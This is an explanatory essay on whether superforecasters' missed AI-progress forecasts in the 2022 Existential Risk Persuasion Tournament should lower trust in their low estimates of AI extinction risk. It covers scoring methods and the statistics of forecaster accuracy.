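# Should superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress lower our trust in their low estimates of AI extinction risk?

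## The tournament, its extinction estimates and its missed AI forecasts

A central finding of forecasting research is that a small minority of people, called superforecasters, are consistently much better than everyone else at assigning probabilities to future events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, run by Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock, asked nearly ninety superforecasters how likely artificial intelligence (AI) was to cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 0.38%, while the median among AI specialists was 3%. The superforecasters also predicted how fast AI would improve over the next few years, and by mid-2025 it was clear that they had greatly underestimated its progress. The dispute is over whether this error is a reason to trust their extinction estimate less.

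### Who the superforecasters are

The label comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Tetlock that competed in a forecasting tournament funded by the US government. *Research summary prediction polling* lists questions such as whether a certain ruler would fall, how likely an armed conflict was and what a commodity would cost. Each question had clear criteria for its answer, so the organisers could score every forecast. Forecasters could revise their probabilities daily until the answer was known. The project won, and its best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts across 200 questions.

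The most accurate individuals became the superforecasters. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), they make up about 1.5% of a self-selected pool of interested people. They qualify solely through a record of accurate answers, whatever their credentials or specialist knowledge. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) that the superforecasters he recruited had built their records over a year or two on short-run, mostly geopolitical questions, and that research supports the view that they stay accurate on such questions. Those records provide little evidence of their accuracy on AI research and none of their accuracy on events eighty years away.

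### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The organisers wanted systematic estimates of the largest risks to humanity. Earlier estimates had come mostly from individual authors. The organisers also wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether accuracy on short-run questions was associated with particular views about the long run.

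Sources differ on how many people were in each group. A post Hadshar wrote jointly with the institute lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its table shows 88 superforecasters answering the question on AI extinction. The two totals were almost certainly swapped, and the correct count is 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts came from several fields, including AI, biological risk, nuclear risk and climate, and only about thirty were AI experts.

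Everyone estimated the risk of catastrophe and extinction from each main source by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each participant also received a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions, on matters such as AI progress and energy technology, and could answer more. The work went through four stages:

1. Participants forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
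3. The organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and the members argued and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the forecasts of other teams and made its last changes.

Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words in total. The organisers offered prizes for rationales that improved other people's forecasts. Clancy (2023) reports in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* that participants typically put in dozens of hours, and that the organisers would award prizes for accuracy on the 2024 and 2030 questions once those dates had passed.

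Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially shifted the other's views. The 2022 estimates therefore reflect two separate bodies of opinion and cannot be treated as a consensus.

The makeup of the expert group matters when its estimates are compared with the superforecasters'. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that, according to the full results, about 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a long-standing interest in existential risk, against 9% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was himself worried about AI, wrote that he had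 not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a fraction of the participants. *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes his account at length.

### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 20% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so researchers need a measure that works over many forecasts. The usual one is the Brier score, the squared distance between the probability and the outcome:

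Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability given to the event, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

One of the tournament's questions, simplified, was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. One did. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, which scores (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955. Domain experts had given it 8.6%, which scores (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835. Both are very bad scores. If no system had succeeded, the same forecasts would have scored 0.0005 and 0.007, both close to perfect.

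The rule also rewards honesty. If someone believes that an event has probability q but reports p, they should expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

The scoring rule is nearly useless for extinction forecasts. Nobody could collect a prize after extinction, and if humanity survives to 2100, a forecast of 0.38% scores 0.00001 and one of 3% scores 0.0009. Those scores would hardly distinguish the two forecasters, and they would come decades too late to help anyone.

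The organisers responded with reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting other forecasters' forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the basic version. Organisers randomly assign highly accurate forecasters to two teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. If the teams cannot collude, and each expects the other to think hard about the question, a team can best predict the other's forecast by working out the most defensible answer itself. Forecasters get feedback within days, even on a question about 2100.

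Some experimental evidence supports reciprocal scoring. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, randomly assigned some forecasters to this method and others to ordinary scoring, using questions whose answers would later become known. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. No comparable test exists for forecasts that run to the end of the century.

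In the 2022 tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. A participant who privately put the risk at 5% but expected a superforecaster median of 0.5% could enter both numbers, and the reciprocal score would depend on the second. The incentive therefore applied more directly to predicting other people's opinions than to the participant's own estimate.

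The best reciprocal scorers were also less worried about AI. Hadshar reports that among the top fifth, the median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 was 0.088% for 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for 5 AI experts. These results don't necessarily support the low estimates, because superforecasters owed their advantage to predicting one another and were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they could have scored well through familiarity, without any special insight into the risk.

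### What they said about extinction

In the tournament, "extinction" meant that AI would either cause human extinction or reduce the world population to below 5,000. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. *The Extinction Tournament* notes that perhaps nothing in recorded history would count even as a catastrophe, since the enormous death tolls of the Black Death and the Mongol conquests accumulated over decades.

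The medians for AI were as follows, with the number of people answering in brackets.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The institute's publications often call the second group "domain experts", meaning experts in the domain of the question, so the 3% and the 12% come from the AI experts alone. The also quoted figures of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters are the medians for extinction from any cause.

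The AI experts' median estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for an AI catastrophe by then is nearly six times as high. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests that superforecasters expected fewer than one in five AI catastrophes to end in extinction, and AI experts about one in four. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the two medians come from separate questions.

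General pessimism among the experts does not explain the whole gap, because both groups gave about 0.004% for extinction from natural causes such as asteroid impacts, where the historical record allows a reasonable base rate. Karger took this agreement as a sign that the disagreement over AI and nuclear war has a more specific cause. The superforecasters also considered AI the most likely of the tournament's individual sources to cause extinction, at roughly five times their figure for nuclear weapons (0.074%). When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

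### What they said about AI progress

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers (the count of 172 seems to treat each date as a separate question). Four of the 38 were about specific achievements in AI, and on all four, AI systems did better than either group had thought likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to each of these outcomes.

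| Question | What it measures | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition problems in secondary-school mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions across 57 academic and professional subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Multiple-choice questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal performance in the leading contest for school-age mathematicians | 2.3% | 8.6% |
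| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

MATH, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) and QuALITY are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions on which researchers compare AI systems. The biggest surprise came from the Olympiad, a human contest with new problems every year. Participants had forecast the year in which an AI would win gold, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The domain experts also underestimated AI progress. They gave an average probability of 24.6% to events that all happened, though on each question their probability was between two and four times the superforecasters'. This difference was less visible at first. The institute's first report, in a passage that *The Extinction Tournament* reproduces, found little or no difference between the groups' forecasts of AI performance on the same three benchmarks in 2030. Two groups can agree on where a technology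 will stand in eight years and still disagree about how likely it is to get there early, and fast progress reveals that disagreement.

The superforecasters also underestimated the cost of training AI. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but by the summer of 2023 a leaked estimate already put the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at $63 million. A leaked estimate is weaker evidence than a published benchmark score.

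Despite these misses, the superforecasters were about as accurate overall as the experts answering in their own fields. Across all 38 questions, the tournament's best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. They overestimated progress in climate technology, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between individual participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The poor record that might count against the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of AI extinction risk is therefore specific to AI, and so far it rests on a handful of questions.

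More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most mental tasks) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the domain experts gave it 9%.

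## The argument for a discount, premise by premise

In 2023, people took the superforecasters' low estimate of AI risk seriously mainly because of superforecasters' past success. In *tetlock on low ai xrisk*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user compared the median estimates of superforecasters and domain experts and pointed out that superforecasters had done much better in Tetlock's earlier research. The user concluded, "We should all revise our views on AI xrisk" (existential risk). In *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), the blogger behind Wash Park Prophet also trusted superforecasters over experts because of their better track record.

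### Why the track record mattered so much

People can reasonably defer to someone on a question they can't settle themselves if that person knows the subject well, gives arguments that others can check, or has been right many times before. The reason to defer to the superforecasters on AI was almost entirely their past accuracy, since nobody had selected them for their knowledge of AI.

The case for a discount is that if success on questions about elections and wars was a reason to believe superforecasters about AI, then failure on questions about AI is a reason to believe them less. It would be inconsistent to count the successes and ignore the failures, especially when the failures are more closely related to AI extinction risk.

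Superforecasters' bad record on AI can weaken the case for deferring to them without being evidence about the true risk. If a thermometer turns out to be faulty, its reading of 20 degrees is no longer evidence about the room, but the room may still be at 20 degrees. The sensible response is to return to the estimate one would have held without the superforecasters. That means undoing any change made out of deference to them, whether it was lowering a high estimate of AI risk or raising a very low one.

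The general claim that superforecasters beat experts is also less well supported than the 2023 posts suggest. In the comparison people usually cite, an algorithm combined the superforecasters' predictions, while the experts traded in a prediction market with little activity. When both groups used prediction markets, they performed about equally well.

### The four premises

In its strongest form, the argument for a discount runs as follows:

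1. Superforecasters gave a low probability to AI progress that then happened.
2. They did so because of a defect in how they judge AI, and not because of bad luck.
3. The same defect affects their estimates of extinction risk.
4. Those estimates therefore deserve less trust than they had before.

Each step can fail even if the other three are sound, and different evidence bears on each.

**Did they really underestimate AI progress?** This premise has the best support, since superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to four outcomes that all occurred. It could still mislead if the questions with known answers are unrepresentative. A prediction that something will take decades can be proved wrong at any time, while a prediction that it will happen by 2030 can't be proved wrong until then. The Olympiad question has this problem because only an early gold medal could have settled it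 by 2025, but the three benchmark questions don't, because they asked for the best score by a set date. The questions due in 2030 will give a fairer sample, since many will have an answer whether progress is fast or slow.

**Do the misses reflect a defect or bad luck?** Events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, so a single miss is weak evidence of a defect. Four misses would be stronger evidence if they were independent, but all four may have followed from one development, the rapid improvement of language models. Anyone who didn't foresee that would have missed on every question it affected.

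The superforecasters' estimates may have been overconfident as well as too low. AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, reports in *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* that computing power per dollar and spending on training both looked likely to easily pass the superforecasters' 95th percentile estimates. A forecaster thinks the true value has only a 5% chance of exceeding their 95th percentile estimate. If AISafety.info's projection is right, the superforecasters' ranges were too narrow, although the same AI boom could explain both surprises.

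Superforecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies, which makes it harder to explain why they underestimated progress in AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but they captured 0.01 million. Superforecasters may have a specific blind spot about AI, or they may simply overestimate progress in some technologies and underestimate it in others.

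Two further kinds of evidence would help decide between these explanations. The reasons participants wrote down in 2022 might contain an identifiable mistake about AI, and their later forecasts would show whether they corrected themselves or kept missing in the same direction.

**Does the defect affect the extinction estimate?** The answer depends on how a forecaster arrived at 0.38%. Suppose that AI can cause extinction by 2100 only if sufficiently powerful AI exists by then. In that case:

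P(extinction) = P(powerful AI) × P(extinction, given powerful AI)

Two forecasters can reach the same estimate of extinction risk, 0.38%, from very different beliefs. One might think that powerful AI is 90% likely and would then have a 0.42% chance of causing extinction. The other might think that powerful AI is only 4% likely but would then have a 9.5% chance of causing extinction. Both could have underestimated AI progress on the 2022 questions.

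Evidence of faster progress should affect the two forecasters' extinction estimates very differently. Even if the first forecaster became certain that powerful AI was coming, their estimate would rise only to 0.42%. If the second raised the chance of powerful AI from 4% to 40%, their estimate would rise tenfold, to 3.8%.

In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander thought that the superforecasters resembled the first of these people. He argued that most participants already expected artificial general intelligence by 2100, so they mainly disagreed about whether it would be catastrophic. News that AI was coming sooner would therefore change little. He accepted that faster progress might raise the risk by leaving less time to work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), but he doubted that people with estimates near 0.4% were reasoning that way.

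Alexander also tried to estimate how large a revision might be. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe had risen from 6% to 15% between summer 2022 and summer 2023. A proportional rise would take the superforecasters' estimate of catastrophe from about 2% to 5%. However, when the Forecasting Research Institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, most did not want to change their forecasts. That was weak evidence that the error didn't matter, since the sample was small and most of the AI misses were not yet known.

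*How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* offers the opposite explanation, that the low estimates may rest largely on confidence that AI won't transform the world soon. The superforecasters gave only a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as AI that brings economic growth of at least 15% in a single year. If so, underestimating the speed of AI progress could have lowered their extinction estimates a great deal.

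Alexander and AISafety.info can both be right about the forecasts they cite, because artificial general intelligence and 15% growth are different events. A superforecaster might expect machines as capable as people but also expect regulation and slow adoption to keep growth fairly ordinary. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the AI experts gave a 25% chance of 15% growth before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. He considered this gap a key part of the disagreement about risk. The 2% to 3% is lower than the 3.75% for 2070, which would be inconsistent for a single forecaster, so the two figures probably come from separate questions.

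The inaccurate benchmark forecasts are thus only indirect evidence against the extinction estimate. Superforecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but their extinction estimate may depend more on how AI would change the economy and whether people could control it. Conditional forecasts, in which participants estimate how dangerous AI would be if it arrived early, could show how much the extinction estimate depends on the speed of AI progress.

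**Does the estimate therefore deserve less trust?** Even if the defect affects the estimate, superforecasters may also exaggerate tiny probabilities, and the two errors could roughly cancel out. Karger pointed out that researchers know very little about how well people forecast very unlikely events. People may struggle to tell a 1% chance from one in a million, in which case the true risk could be lower than either group's estimate. Tests on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, would show whether people generally exaggerate tiny probabilities.

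Some readers may also have had no trust in the superforecasters' estimate to begin with. Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, wrote that the tournament had not changed his views at all. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 50%, counting outcomes that permanently ruin humanity's prospects as well as extinction. Since he had never given the superforecasters' estimate any weight, their underestimates of AI progress could not lower his trust in it.

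### Three meanings of "discount"

People who agree that the estimate deserves less trust may still draw different conclusions. They may give it less weight relative to other sources, correct it upward, or keep it as their best guess but treat it as more uncertain.

Suppose a reader starts by giving 80% weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% and 20% to the AI experts' 3%. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 0.38% + 0.2 × 3%, or about 0.90%. The table shows how each kind of discount would affect it. The sizes of the changes are invented for illustration.

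| Kind of discount | What changes | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Less weight | Each group now gets 50% | 1.69% |
| Upward correction | The reader triples the superforecasters' figure to 1.14% and keeps the original weights | 1.51% |
| More uncertainty | The superforecasters' figure may be right, ten times too high or ten times too low | 0.63% to 3.64%, with 0.90% still in the middle |

Only the upward correction requires the reader to know that the superforecasters' estimate is too low. Giving the superforecasters less weight moves the combined estimate towards the other source's estimate. If that source were a sceptic who put the risk at 0.04%, the same change of weights would lower the combined estimate from 0.31% to 0.21%.

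We can also become less certain of the estimate without knowing whether it is too high or too low, and this can still raise the number that a decision-maker should use. If the three possibilities in the last row are equally likely, the average estimate is 1.72%, nearly twice the middle one. Correcting the superforecasters' figure would add 3.42 percentage points if it were ten times too low, but remove only 0.34 if it were ten times too high. The higher average depends on treating errors as multiples. If the estimate were equally likely to be 0.2 percentage points too high or too low, the average would not change.

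Superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress are a fairly direct reason to give their extinction estimates less weight or treat them as more uncertain, because both responses follow from finding that a source is less reliable than it seemed. Raising the estimates requires a further argument that people who expect AI to progress too slowly also underestimate its danger.

### Unreliable, or less reliable than the experts?

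Superforecasters could be poor judges of AI risk and still be the best available, so whether they are reliable is a separate question from whether they are less reliable than domain experts.

The tournament gives little reason for confidence in either group's absolute accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, across the 38 resolved questions, individual participants did no better than a rule that always predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions favored these rules because they were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Each group's median did much better than its typical member, and there was weak evidence that medians beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule. The 0.38% estimate is itself a median, so the poor results of individuals are weaker evidence against it than they first appear.

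Dickens rejects the experts' figures as well as the superforecasters'. He cites a 2023 survey in which AI experts gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. They gave 10% to the same result happening because people could not control AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. This inconsistency suggests that knowing about AI doesn't guarantee that someone will estimate probabilities carefully.

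It is harder to say whether we should trust the experts more than the superforecasters, because the experts' forecasts were off too. They were clearly more accurate than the superforecasters on the four AI outcomes, which is some reason to give their views on AI more weight. But climate technology experts also expected more progress in their own field than superforecasters did, and their median forecasts of $3.50 for hydrogen and 0.60 million tonnes for carbon capture were both further from the truth. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, and AI happened to be the field where this made their forecasts more accurate. If so, the AI experts' better score is only modest evidence that they understand AI's dangers better.

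If both groups lose the same amount of credibility, their relative weights stay the same and so does the combined estimate, but the reader should be less sure of it. This is close to Karger's position. He told Rodriguez and Harris that there was a case for trusting superforecasters because of their record, and for trusting experts if AI was changing too fast for outsiders to follow. But he resisted taking a weighted average of the two groups' estimates, because both might be wrong in the same direction.

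Karger also noted that both groups might be unrepresentative. The tournament may have missed some of the most worried experts, who may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend fifty hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about the danger, so the tournament may also have missed some of the least worried superforecasters.

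Karger recommended testing a decision with both 0.3% and 3%. If the best choice is the same, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision. If it changes, the decision-maker should be uncertain and may need to think again. Rodriguez objected that people sometimes need a single number, and Karger's approach doesn't provide one. Karger also thought it "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of results to show who was right about the long run. He said this in 2024, before the institute had scored the resolved questions, though he already expected the superforecasters to be further off than the experts on the cost of training AI.

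### How much trust there was to withdraw

Alexander's own estimate shows roughly how much one well-informed reader deferred to the tournament. Beforehand, he put the chance of extinction from AI at about 33%. He felt torn between trusting his own reasoning and respecting a large group of experts and proven forecasters. The weak arguments that McCluskey had described pushed him towards his own judgement, and he settled on 20% to 25%. He acknowledged that this was still far above the 5% to 10% he thought the tournament could justify, even after allowing for recent events.

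His shift matches a weighted average that gives about 25% to 40% of the weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% and the rest to his original estimate, although he did not describe it that way. If someone in his position halved the superforecasters' weight because they had underestimated AI progress, the person's estimate would rise back to between 26.5% and 29%.

The consequences are greater for someone who had simply adopted 0.38%. If they had no earlier view to return to, they must either find a source they have better reason to trust or accept a much wider range.

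## Whether more accurate forecasters give different risk estimates

A reader looking for a better source could turn to the most accurate individuals, whether they were superforecasters or experts. If the people who did best on the tournament's early questions were clearly more or less worried about extinction than everyone else, that would be some reason to give their estimates more weight. By mid-2025 enough questions had answers for a first attempt at this comparison, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

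### Near parity between the groups

The 38 resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI, and some were much harder than others. Raw Brier scores would penalise anyone who happened to answer the hard ones. Researchers usually deal with this by comparing each forecaster with other people who answered the same question, as Atanasov and Himmelstein explain in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023):

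standardised score = (forecaster's Brier score − average Brier score on the question) ÷ standard deviation of Brier scores on the question

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. If the average score on a question is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.10, a forecaster who scores 0.10 is one standard deviation better than average. Averaging a forecaster's differences from the average, in standard deviations, over many questions measures their overall accuracy.

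The Forecasting Research Institute also reported its results in standard deviations, which translate into percentiles if scores follow a bell curve.

| Comparison | Gap in standard deviations | Equivalent gap between individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate and least accurate groups of participants | 0.18 | 57th and 50th percentiles |
| Median participant and educated members of the public | 1.82 | 50th and 3rd percentiles |
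| A median of many forecasts and a typical individual forecast | About 1 | 84th and 50th percentiles |

The gap in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant, since chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 0.3 between two groups of 80 to 90 people. The study therefore doesn't show whether superforecasters or experts answering in their own fields were more accurate, even though the two groups disagreed widely about the risk of extinction from AI.

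The much larger gap between participants and the public shows that the questions could detect large differences in skill, but they were less suited to ranking people who were all fairly good. Many questions were about unlikely events, which made the simple no-change rule hard to beat and also made it hard to tell good forecasters apart. Suppose one forecaster gives an unlikely event a 1% chance and another gives it 3%. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0009. Standardising the scores can turn this tiny difference into a large one, although the forecaster who said 3% may have judged the risk better.

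Using a median improved accuracy by more than five times the difference in accuracy between the groups. A median cancels out individual mistakes in different directions, but not a mistake that most of the group makes, so both groups' medians still underestimated AI progress.

### Accuracy and long-run risk

The institute then calculated the correlation between participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of each long-run risk. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a positive one would mean that more accurate participants tended to give higher risk estimates. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

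The institute also sorted participants into quarters by accuracy and compared each quarter's median estimate of risk by 2100. This can reveal patterns that a correlation misses, such as the best and worst forecasters both being more worried than those in the middle. If all 169 participants were included, each quarter would contain about 42 people, so a few answers could shift the median. The institute estimated the uncertainty in each median by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the people in a quarter, with repeats allowed, and seeing how much the median varies. It concluded that near-term accuracy was not consistently associated with any particular view of the long-run risks.

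The study doesn't support the claim that the tournament's most accurate members were the least worried, which would have helped defend the 0.38% estimate. It also doesn't support the opposite claim, that they were the most worried, which would have helped critics of that estimate.

### How much a result of zero leaves open

A study can find a correlation near zero because there is no relationship or because it is too small to detect one. With about 100 people, the 95% margin of error around a correlation of zero is approximately:

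±1.96 ÷ √(100 − 3) = ±0.20

The margin would be about 0.15 for all 169 participants and nearly 0.4 for the 29 AI experts alone.

A correlation of 0.20 could mean a large difference in estimates of extinction risk, because these estimates vary enormously from person to person. The most accurate quarter of forecasters would average about 2.5 standard deviations higher in accuracy than the least accurate quarter. If, for illustration, one standard deviation in risk estimates were a factor of ten, a correlation of 0.20 would mean that the two groups' typical estimates differed by a factor of 10^(0.20 × 2.5), or about three. A study of this size could therefore miss a threefold difference between the groups' estimates.

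Luck in the accuracy scores makes a real relationship even harder to see. Someone's score on 38 questions is only a rough measure of their skill, and noise of this kind shrinks correlations in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of accuracy scores × reliability of risk estimates)

"Reliability" is the correlation between two separate measurements of the same thing. Researchers can measure it for forecasters by splitting the questions into two sets and checking whether the people who did well on one set also did well on the other. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected several such results, including a correlation of 0.75 among 515 forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, who answered an average of about 21 questions in each set. In a later tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the correlation was 0.36 for 326 people who signed up on the web and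 0.54 for 547 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

The reliability of the risk estimates is harder to judge. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, cites a study in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included example odds of unlikely events. The tournament's participants had months to think and discuss, so their answers were probably steadier. The table uses an assumed reliability of 0.80 for their risk estimates, which is fairly generous.

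| Reliability of accuracy scores | How a true correlation of 0.30 would appear | True correlations compatible with an observed zero (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.37 to 0.37 |
| 0.54 | 0.20 | −0.30 to 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | −0.26 to 0.26 |

With the least reliable scores, a study of 100 people would find a statistically significant correlation only a little over a third of the time if the true correlation were 0.30. The tournament's scores may well be towards the unreliable end of the range. Participants did not have to answer every question, so many will have answered fewer than 38. The superforecasters had also all qualified by being accurate, so the differences in skill among them are smaller and harder to measure.

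The study does make a strong relationship unlikely. If the true correlation were 0.60, the measured correlation would be about 0.32 even with the least reliable scores in the table, and a study of 100 people would usually detect that. So differences in near-term accuracy across all topics probably aren't the main reason some participants thought extinction was so much more likely than others did.

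Even if accuracy on near-term questions had exactly zero correlation with estimates of extinction risk, the more accurate forecasters could still be better at judging that risk. Suppose the true risk is 1%. Three accurate forecasters estimate it at 0.5%, 1% and 2%, while three inaccurate ones estimate it at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Both groups have a median of 1%, but the accurate forecasters are closer to the truth overall. The institute could test whether better forecasters gave higher or lower estimates, but not whether their estimates were closer to the truth, because nobody knows the true risk.

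### Skill at predicting other forecasters

By contrast, the tournament participants who did best at reciprocal scoring, which measures skill at predicting other people's forecasts, gave lower estimates of AI risk. Researchers call this skill intersubjective accuracy because they compare forecasts with other people's judgements instead of with events. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced its first findings in July 2023, it reported that these participants also gave lower estimates for risks from all sources.

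Other research suggests that intersubjective accuracy, or how close a person's forecasts are to the crowd's, can help identify accurate forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a study in which 175 people made repeated forecasts of 11 events in politics, economics and public health. The researchers split the events into a set of five and a set of six in all 462 possible ways. On average, closeness to the crowd on one set had a correlation of about 0.44 with accuracy on the other. Crowds are usually more accurate than most of their members, so people who agree with the crowd tend to be accurate too. The measure was slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than excellent ones.

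Judging forecasters by their agreement with the crowd works only if the crowd isn't biased. Suppose the crowd gives an AI achievement a 10% chance, and the achievement then happens. A forecaster who also said 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81, while one who said 40% agrees less with the crowd but gets a better score of 0.36. The tournament's participants made this kind of shared error about AI progress, so on those questions, agreement with the crowd would have identified the wrong people as the best forecasters. People disagree about whether the superforecasters' consensus about extinction is also biased, and a score that assumes it is unbiased can't settle that disagreement.

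The tournament's measure was somewhat different, since participants predicted the group medians separately from their own forecasts. But people often use their own opinion as a guide to what others think, and a superforecaster who believed the risk was 0.3% would have found it easier to guess what other superforecasters would say. That alone could produce a correlation between low risk estimates and accurate predictions of the group medians.

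The Forecasting Research Institute also noted that people who are good at reciprocal scoring tend to be accurate about the near future, but that it is unclear whether they are more accurate about the distant future.

The 2023 and 2025 results are compatible. Suppose intersubjective accuracy had a correlation of −0.30 with risk estimates and 0.44 with accuracy about events. If accuracy about events were related to risk estimates only through intersubjective accuracy, their correlation would be just −0.30 × 0.44, or −0.13, which could easily have gone undetected in the 2025 study. But people hoped intersubjective accuracy would stand in for accuracy about events. Now that accuracy about events can be measured directly, the absence of a clear relationship in 2025 is a reason to put less weight on the 2023 finding.

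### One score for many subjects

The 2025 correlations have another limitation for a question about AI, which is that the accuracy score combines all the subjects. Only four of the 38 questions were about specific AI achievements. Suppose that every question counted equally, that people's results on different questions were unrelated, and that only accuracy on those four had anything to do with risk estimates. A correlation of 0.50 between accuracy on the four AI questions and risk estimates would then appear in the combined score as:

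0.50 × √(4 ÷ 38) = 0.16

A study of 100 people would miss this more often than not.

Accuracy on other subjects is only a moderately good guide to accuracy on AI. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite Tetlock's 2005 research on political experts, which compared their forecasts inside and outside their specialities. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The correlation between experts' calibration inside and outside their speciality was 0.39. The correlation was 0.31 for their ability to give higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't.

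Combining subjects could also hide opposite relationships between accuracy and risk estimates. Someone who habitually gives low probabilities to dramatic events would do well on questions about disasters that did not happen and badly on questions about AI achievements that did. They would probably also give a low estimate of extinction risk. If some forecasters were like this, low risk estimates would go with good scores on disasters and bad scores on AI, so the overall correlation could be close to zero.

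The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives correlations only for accuracy across all subjects. The experts did better than the superforecasters on the four AI questions and were more worried about extinction, which suggests that accuracy about AI may go with worry. But comparing the two groups can't establish this link, because they differed in many other ways, such as their ties to effective altruism.

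Scoring individuals on just those four questions would not solve the problem. Since all four achievements happened, someone who expected AI to succeed at everything would have scored highest without any skill at judging which advances were likely. A better test would also include questions on which AI enthusiasts turn out to be wrong.

### A survey of people who worry about AI

A survey by AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI, comes closer to this. It asked people to predict AI's performance and influence at the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after the organisers filtered the data, though every question was optional.

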